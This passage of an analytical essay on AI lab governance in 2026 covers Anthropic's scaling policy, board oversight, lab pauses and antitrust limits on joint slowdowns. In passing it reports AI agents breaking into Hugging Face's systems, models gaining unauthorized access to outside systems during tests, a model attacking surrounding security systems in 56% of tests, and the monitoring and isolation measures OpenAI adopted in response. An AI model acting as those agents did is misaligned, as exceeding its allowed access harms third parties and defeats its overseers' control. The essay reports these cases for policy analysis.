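The rule gives the decision to the right people, since only directors and trustees could plausibly weigh Anthropic's interests against the world's. But Anthropic does not say who determines whether the marginal argument played a major role or just a part, and management writes the report. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a vote could emphasize the evidence that absolute risk was low.

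The board also approves the report, not the model. Anthropic can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis, but the policy doesn't require the board to approve it. Williams and Freund suggested fixing this by having the board sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

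The directors may never have had to vote under this rule. In August 2026, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low in absolute terms, so it did not need the marginal argument for that risk.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with Time in February 2026. He said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense if competitors were advancing rapidly. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, calling the move away from implied promises to pause alone "the biggest change of RSP v3". Karnofsky also thought adequate regulation did not look likely.

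A better argument for the change, to my mind the best one available to Anthropic, concerns honesty, so it deserves stating in full.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used its exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could admit that it was unlikely to pause and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option, though their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

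They still list serious drawbacks to removing the public promise. Breaking it would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, so without it, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that a leading lab considered the danger real, which is the kind of action Toner and her co-authors called a costly signal in their 2023 paper. Publishing a risk report that describes the danger as unacceptable and then defends going ahead would not have the same effect.

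Some critics object more to how Anthropic presented the promise than to its removal. Despite the exception, many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong had particular reason to feel misled, because Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had published a post there in October 2023 titled "RSPs are pauses done right". People who joined or supported Anthropic believing the promise was binding cannot easily tell how much to trust its new commitments.

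Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy behind the policy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other labs adopt the leading lab's good practices, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then running two races and drawing others into both. He thinks this isn't worth it because he believes the safety standard at the "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He also argues that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the example would have less effect.

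This objection matters to the marginal argument because Anthropic counts the loss of its influence as a reason not to pause. If a lab in second place keeps most of its influence, that reason is weaker and the case for pausing improves. Rivals imitated Anthropic's safety framework in 2023, when OpenAI had the better-known models, which gives Mowshowitz some support.

Williams and Freund also argued that if no lab can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly addressed this criticism. In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development, following his September plan for pacing the frontier.

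### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy when it updated its website on December 2, 2026. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

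Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it sees AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, or expects to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and with still faster progress likely to follow. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

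Anthropic has found this hard to define. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

Outsiders had already disputed Anthropic's measurements. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then.

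The disagreement was partly about presentation. Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. A director who heard only "less than 2" would not have known how close the decision was. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it since.

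The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed it, but calls this assessment uncertain. If Anthropic will soon have such a model, the board must decide whether competitors will too, and if so, whether those competitors can all show that their safeguards are strong. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

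Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Lotz reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model in research to improve later ones. Neither step settles whether Anthropic now has a duty to delay.

### What a director would need to know

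To apply the marginal test honestly, a director should assess her own lab's absolute risk before anyone mentions competitors. Anthropic already requires its risk reports to state absolute risk separately. If that risk is unacceptable in itself, she knows that the whole case for continuing depends on what rivals would do, and she can examine that claim carefully.

She then needs estimates of how much activity would move to those rivals during a pause of a given length and how much more dangerous they are. Small errors can reverse the answer. In the second example, if 40% of the activity moves, a pause lowers the total from 10 to 9.6 when the rival is twice as risky, but raises it to 10.4 when the rival is three times as risky. She should ask for a range for each estimate and the evidence behind it, including what happened to customers and staff after earlier delays.

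A board will usually have poor evidence about rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Its own directors can ask to see that material, but directors at OpenAI or Google cannot, and Anthropic's directors have no such access to what those companies withhold. Competition makes labs hide the facts their rivals' boards would need to judge whether a pause was safe.

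If the labs allowed it, an evaluator that worked inside several of them could tell each board whether the other labs' safeguards were weaker, without revealing how those labs' models worked.

She should also ask whether the rivals' risk is fixed. If their boards are waiting for her lab to move, or would match a safeguard it adopted, she has some influence over the 8 points in the first example. A board can find out by asking management what it has offered competitors and how they replied.

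Finally, a director who has to approve a decision based on marginal risk should get an opinion from someone who does not work for the chief executive. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, which they may get up to a week after the board does. It does not yet require them to finish before the directors vote, but a director can refuse to vote until the review arrives.

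## Labs that held back alone in 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected careless rivals to set the pace if it stopped. Four episodes from 2026 help test that forecast. Anthropic held back by choice in two of them, the government restrained Anthropic and then OpenAI in another, and OpenAI paused some of its own training in the last. As far as outsiders know, no board made any of these decisions.

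### Anthropic turns down the Pentagon

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to agree to work on the US military's classified networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that these purposes would include weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield use. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

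The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in either use, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. If that was true, the exceptions would have restricted the military little, and the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not. Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer shortly before a February 27 deadline, putting a $200 million contract at risk. He said that Anthropic's contracts had never included the two uses and that in such cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Anthropic's board, which had recently added a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, is not publicly known to have voted on the decision.

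OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day that Anthropic's collapsed, according to Deseret News (2026). OpenAI said that it held to the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against letting AI make high-stakes decisions, and that its contract offered "better guarantees" than Anthropic's original one. The day before the announcement, Altman had told his staff in a memo that OpenAI would push for the limits Anthropic wanted, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that employees of competing labs had signed open letters supporting Anthropic.

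If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, it adopted Anthropic's restraint when it replaced Anthropic, and the military gained no freedom by switching. But the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for those same terms, so accepting them from OpenAI would be odd. The two contracts probably differ in wording or in who enforces the limits, and OpenAI's summary of its contract doesn't show how much.

The punishment went beyond the lost contract. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational harm, according to CGTN (2026). MeriTalk reported in April that Anthropic could not have Defense Department contracts and that defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors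 could still use Claude for other work, and other agencies could keep using it while the lawsuits continued.

Anthropic had to fight in two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It has won in one court and, so far, lost in the other:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic in August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that officials could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
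- In Washington, a federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13.

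The August ruling changed little at the Pentagon. A week later, senior official Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). In mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found that the Washington decision was still in force.

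In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the same firm explains that the majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A lab can hardly enforce limits on how customers use its model without that kind of ability, so a cautious board that insists on keeping it may lose the company its military business. The designation lowered *b*, the payoff to a lab that cooperates alone in the inequality that Askell and colleagues used. The race models don't account for a customer lowering this payoff, as happened here.

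Investors disagreed about whether the refusal was worth it. Fortune (2026) spoke to six of them in March. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with it, while many others backed the company. Anthropic still went public in November, so the refusal was expensive but far from ruinous. It had no obvious effect on the race, because Anthropic had restricted one customer's use of Claude and kept building the next version.

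### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from almost everyone. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the model's system card, a report on its tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large jump in capabilities. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to hold the model back, and again no board vote is publicly known.

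Anthropic gave the model to defenders instead. Its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted to fix as much software as possible before attackers had an equally good model.

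OpenAI answered quickly:

| Date | Days after Anthropic's announcement | OpenAI's model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | 7 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Users who passed its strictest verification |
| April 23 | 16 | GPT-5.5 | Its customers generally, with safeguards |
| May 7 | 30 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's release of those tools with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout. The best candidate for the first model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026) and opened to software developers a day later. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the UK's AI Security Institute reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network in three of ten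 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in six. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) called GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, and a source told Axios that the less restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with it.

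Anthropic's head start over GPT-5.5, a slightly weaker model, lasted 16 days. OpenAI must have trained most of GPT-5.5 before April 7, so it is unlikely that Anthropic's caution provoked the release or could have prevented it.

The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the announcement had "elements of a publicity stunt" and argued that Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model outperformed competitors'. This was fair for the first two weeks. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale after GPT-5.5 appeared, and it did not launch Claude Fable 5 to the public until June, almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5. The delay lost it an unknown amount of revenue, on top of the credits.

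Defenders used the interval unevenly. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Open-source software, which often relies on volunteers, was harder to repair. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

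A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so 16 days was enough time for about one round of repairs. Many partners had a little longer because they had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

The later record is not much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In September the security analyst Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 claimed findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 2,736 of them, with only 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, which Garrity could not reconcile with the 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the same flaws. These counts appear to leave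 out fixes that companies such as Mozilla made in their own products, where most of the clear successes were.

The 16 days understate what Anthropic achieved in one respect. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards against hacking and kept the less restricted version for vetted defenders. Attackers would get a comparable model without safeguards only when someone published one that anyone could download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which would put that in October or November. Anthropic could do little to postpone that date, but it said in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. A general release in April might therefore have given attackers these capabilities half a year early.

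It is less clear that the restraint spread. OpenAI had started its verified-access program earlier in the year, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, which looks more like a move toward OpenAI's approach than the reverse.

### The government restrains one company at a time

The government intervened three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5 (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Miami Herald, *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after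 release*). Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic announced the suspension, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the use of a model.

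Anthropic got its models back around the start of July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The same article says that OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 a few days earlier at the government's request, and that Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. The evidence for this episode is weaker, because the article mentions the delay only in passing and gives no source for the warning. The delay was apparently short, since GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been out by July 21, when OpenAI distinguished it from a "pre-release" model in its description of the Hugging Face break-in.

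There is no record of either company's board taking part in these decisions, and directors had little to decide. They could have told management to challenge the order in court, but the models would probably have stayed off in the meantime.

An order to one company has much the same weakness as a board's veto. Customers who lost Fable 5 on a Friday night could switch to a competitor's model before Monday. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the security researcher Muhammad Amir writes that, according to Anthropic, people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the suspension removed very little risk. It would not be surprising if Anthropic was right, since Mythos Preview had faced a near-equal within 16 days.

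A government still has two advantages over a board. It can ask the next company to wait, and it seems to have done so within about two weeks, when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Anthropic's directors could not have expected Altman to obey such a request. If the government is willing to restrain other American companies, employees also can't escape its order by taking their work to one of them, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

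Restraining labs one at a time is still a poor substitute for a common rule. Because the government kept the order secret, other labs could not learn from it which capabilities would get a model suspended or which safeguards would get it released. Rivals can at least copy a published safety framework. The government's signals to Anthropic were also hard to reconcile. It penalized the company in March for restricting how the military used Claude, and in June for releasing a model too permissively. A board trying to predict the consequences of caution could reasonably conclude that they depended on what the administration happened to want at the time.

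Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Such a process would apply to every US lab, leaving foreign labs as the main gap.

### OpenAI pauses training

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped some of its own training. Anthropic had promised for more than two years to do the same if necessary, but never had to. According to Forlini's report in Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

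The pause was partial, and OpenAI lifted it in stages. Much of it concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Right after the incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet |
| Over the following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer |
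| August 7 | Paused work on an upcoming model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Said that Astra would be available soon, while still holding back some small experimental runs |

Customer products and much other research continued throughout. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

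The break-in led to the first of these steps, and a separate concern about Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, led to the rest. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on some Astra work the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that the company had voluntarily told the White House.

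Six months after Anthropic withdrew its written rule to hold back, OpenAI followed its own. That rule may change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

This is the only one of the four episodes in which directors had a recorded role. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident, and that management was regularly briefing it on the new controls and their impact. This disclosure is better than none, but OpenAI did not say that the committee had ordered the pause, approved its length or decided when the large run could restart. From the announcements, management appears to have made these decisions while the committee monitored them. Directors who regularly hear how much a control slows research might also start pushing to loosen it, though there is no sign that these directors did.

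Rivals did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after Anthropic mistakenly gave them internet access. Axios concluded that both labs were taking precautions but "neither is stopping". On September 1, the day OpenAI said Astra was nearly ready, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the website mythos.one. Anthropic must have built most of that model before OpenAI's announcement, so its release is weak evidence that Anthropic exploited the pause.

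Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety. The usual worry is that a cautious lab will lose its staff to a faster one. Freedman's claim is a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, but it is consistent with that summer's petition for pacing. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 because the board had removed a popular leader, but by 2026 some of them may have been more likely to leave a lab that refused to slow down.

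Toner welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they must, and need not mean a fixed delay. By that standard, what matters most is how OpenAI used the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the break-in, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but the company credits several long-running alignment projects, so the pause can account for only part of it.

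The security changes are easier to connect to it. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are then supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the July break-in, responders had seen suspicious activity and let it continue.

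### Safer labs and an unchanged pace

OpenAI's stricter isolation may prevent another break-in whatever its rivals do, though nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen.

The repairs from Project Glasswing protect people against every lab's models. If a rival releases an equivalent model after 16 days, withholding a model gains only those 16 days, but any flaw that Mozilla fixed in that time stays fixed. Directors who are considering a delay should therefore ask what somebody could permanently repair during it. A good answer can make the delay worthwhile even when they are certain that a competitor will catch up. If the lab would only be waiting, the argument against delaying alone is much stronger.

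These episodes had no clear effect on the industry's pace. The Pentagon dispute and the government's interventions mostly restricted the use of finished models, and Anthropic kept working with Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public. Only OpenAI paused training. By the earlier lead calculation, a pause delays the frontier only if the leading lab is the one pausing, and in July OpenAI's best public model ranked behind Anthropic's. If Astra was privately ahead of anything Anthropic had, the pause may have delayed the frontier by a few weeks at most.

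OpenAI's new monitoring could slow it down more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. If all of OpenAI's research consisted of running monitored models and its computing power were fixed, ten months of research would take 12. The real slowdown is surely much smaller, because monitoring covers only part of the work and OpenAI keeps adding computers. But the extra computing is needed every year, and a rival that skips the monitoring avoids it. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want its competitors to follow the same rules. When the company announced the pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries".

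## The labs try to slow down together, July to December 2026

The labs that held back in 2026 did so one at a time, and the industry's pace did not visibly change. That summer, their leaders and employees began asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism for labs to coordinate a pause, and by mid-September leaders of four labs had publicly agreed that the whole industry should move more slowly. A joint slowdown would address the problem that each board controls only one company, but American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to one.

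### From a petition to a plan

The employees published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28. Its first 1,134 signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that the option would exist if developers could not keep up with the technology. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the request committed the labs to very little. But a director who favored pacing could now point out that her own company had endorsed the idea.

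On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs should start slowing the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

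Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
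|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get lasting, employee-like access to a lab, check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training | Each lab |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | All those labs, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | Governments |

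Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other labs. Evaluators can tell a lab's rivals whether it is keeping a promise to slow down, though they do not slow the lab down themselves. This raises *p*, the probability a lab assigns to its rival cooperating in the inequality that Askell and colleagues used. Amodei left the actual slowdown to the later steps, which fits Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising to pause alone.

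### How much time a lead over China buys

Even if every American lab joined in, Amodei thought they could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

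This is the single-firm argument applied to a country. It also casts doubt on his hope of gaining a year or two, because Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months. How long American labs could delay with that lead depends on how fast Chinese labs would move if American ones slowed down. The table below assumes a seven-month lead and constant speeds, and gives the total delay to the American frontier by the time China catches up.

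| Chinese labs' speed | American labs stop | American labs go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters of normal | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half of normal | 14 months | China never draws level |

If Chinese labs keep their normal speed, American labs can gain only seven months, whether they stop or spread the delay over 14 months at half speed. They gain more if Chinese labs slow down for lack of American work to copy. Going at half speed then looks better than stopping, although it would also leave Chinese labs more to copy.

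AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. If so, the second step could provide the lower end of what Amodei wants, and anything beyond that would probably need China's agreement.

### Four labs in nine hours

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. Berkowitz records the replies. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

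These replies came from executives, not boards, and none of them committed a lab to a speed, a date or the delay of a particular model.

Altman made a more concrete announcement the same day, telling Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Giving up or postponing a large sale of stock is closer to what Toner and her co-authors called a costly signal. The decision did not slow any training, though, and OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for it.

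Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO ten weeks later. Karpf (2026) had already complained in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Investors disliked the idea of a slowdown, and AI stocks fell the following week. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argued that the market's reaction gave even leaders who sincerely wanted to slow down a strong incentive to keep going. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Companies normally get such assurance from a contract.

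### Why boards can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways:

- Under the **per se rule**, a court automatically condemns certain agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. The companies cannot save the agreement by showing that it did some good.
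- Under the **rule of reason**, which applies in most cases, a court weighs the agreement's benefits for competition against its harm to competition.

An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like a restriction of output. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which labs pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk differs greatly among its four versions:

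| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because the labs have not agreed on anything |
| The labs sign a contract to pause when any lab's model fails | Considerable, since a court might apply the per se rule |
| Each lab promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any lab's model fails | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason |
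| A law or regulation requires it | None |

The labs would argue that they were preventing a catastrophe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that even under the rule of reason, judges may consider only an agreement's effect on competition, so they could not excuse the ban on the ground that competition itself was dangerous.

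Labs would therefore need a narrower argument, for instance that customers will buy more AI if they can trust it. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thought the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and a pause in AI development would be one. The labs might therefore win, but a director could not count on it.

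Customers can sue the labs for three times their losses, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Company law does not protect directors who knowingly have their company break the law, however good their motives, so OpenAI's directors could not rely on their instruction to consider only the mission. Even OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it might create legal problems. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to its help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement.

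Boards still have several legal options. Their companies can lobby together for a law that binds all of them. They can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses. However, the act does not cover agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. Labs could use it to develop a safety test together, but probably not to delay their releases.

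A board can also slow its own lab and hope that others follow, which is legal because similar behavior by competitors does not by itself break the law. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both keep to a slower pace this way if racing is dangerous enough and each expects the other to hold back. Real labs would find it hard to know what to expect from each other without talking, and a court might treat what they said as evidence of an agreement.

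### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, six days after the essay. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They claim that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

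The plaintiffs rely on no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", in this order:

- **September 12:** Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The leaders of the other labs then endorsed his essay.
- **September 14:** Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.
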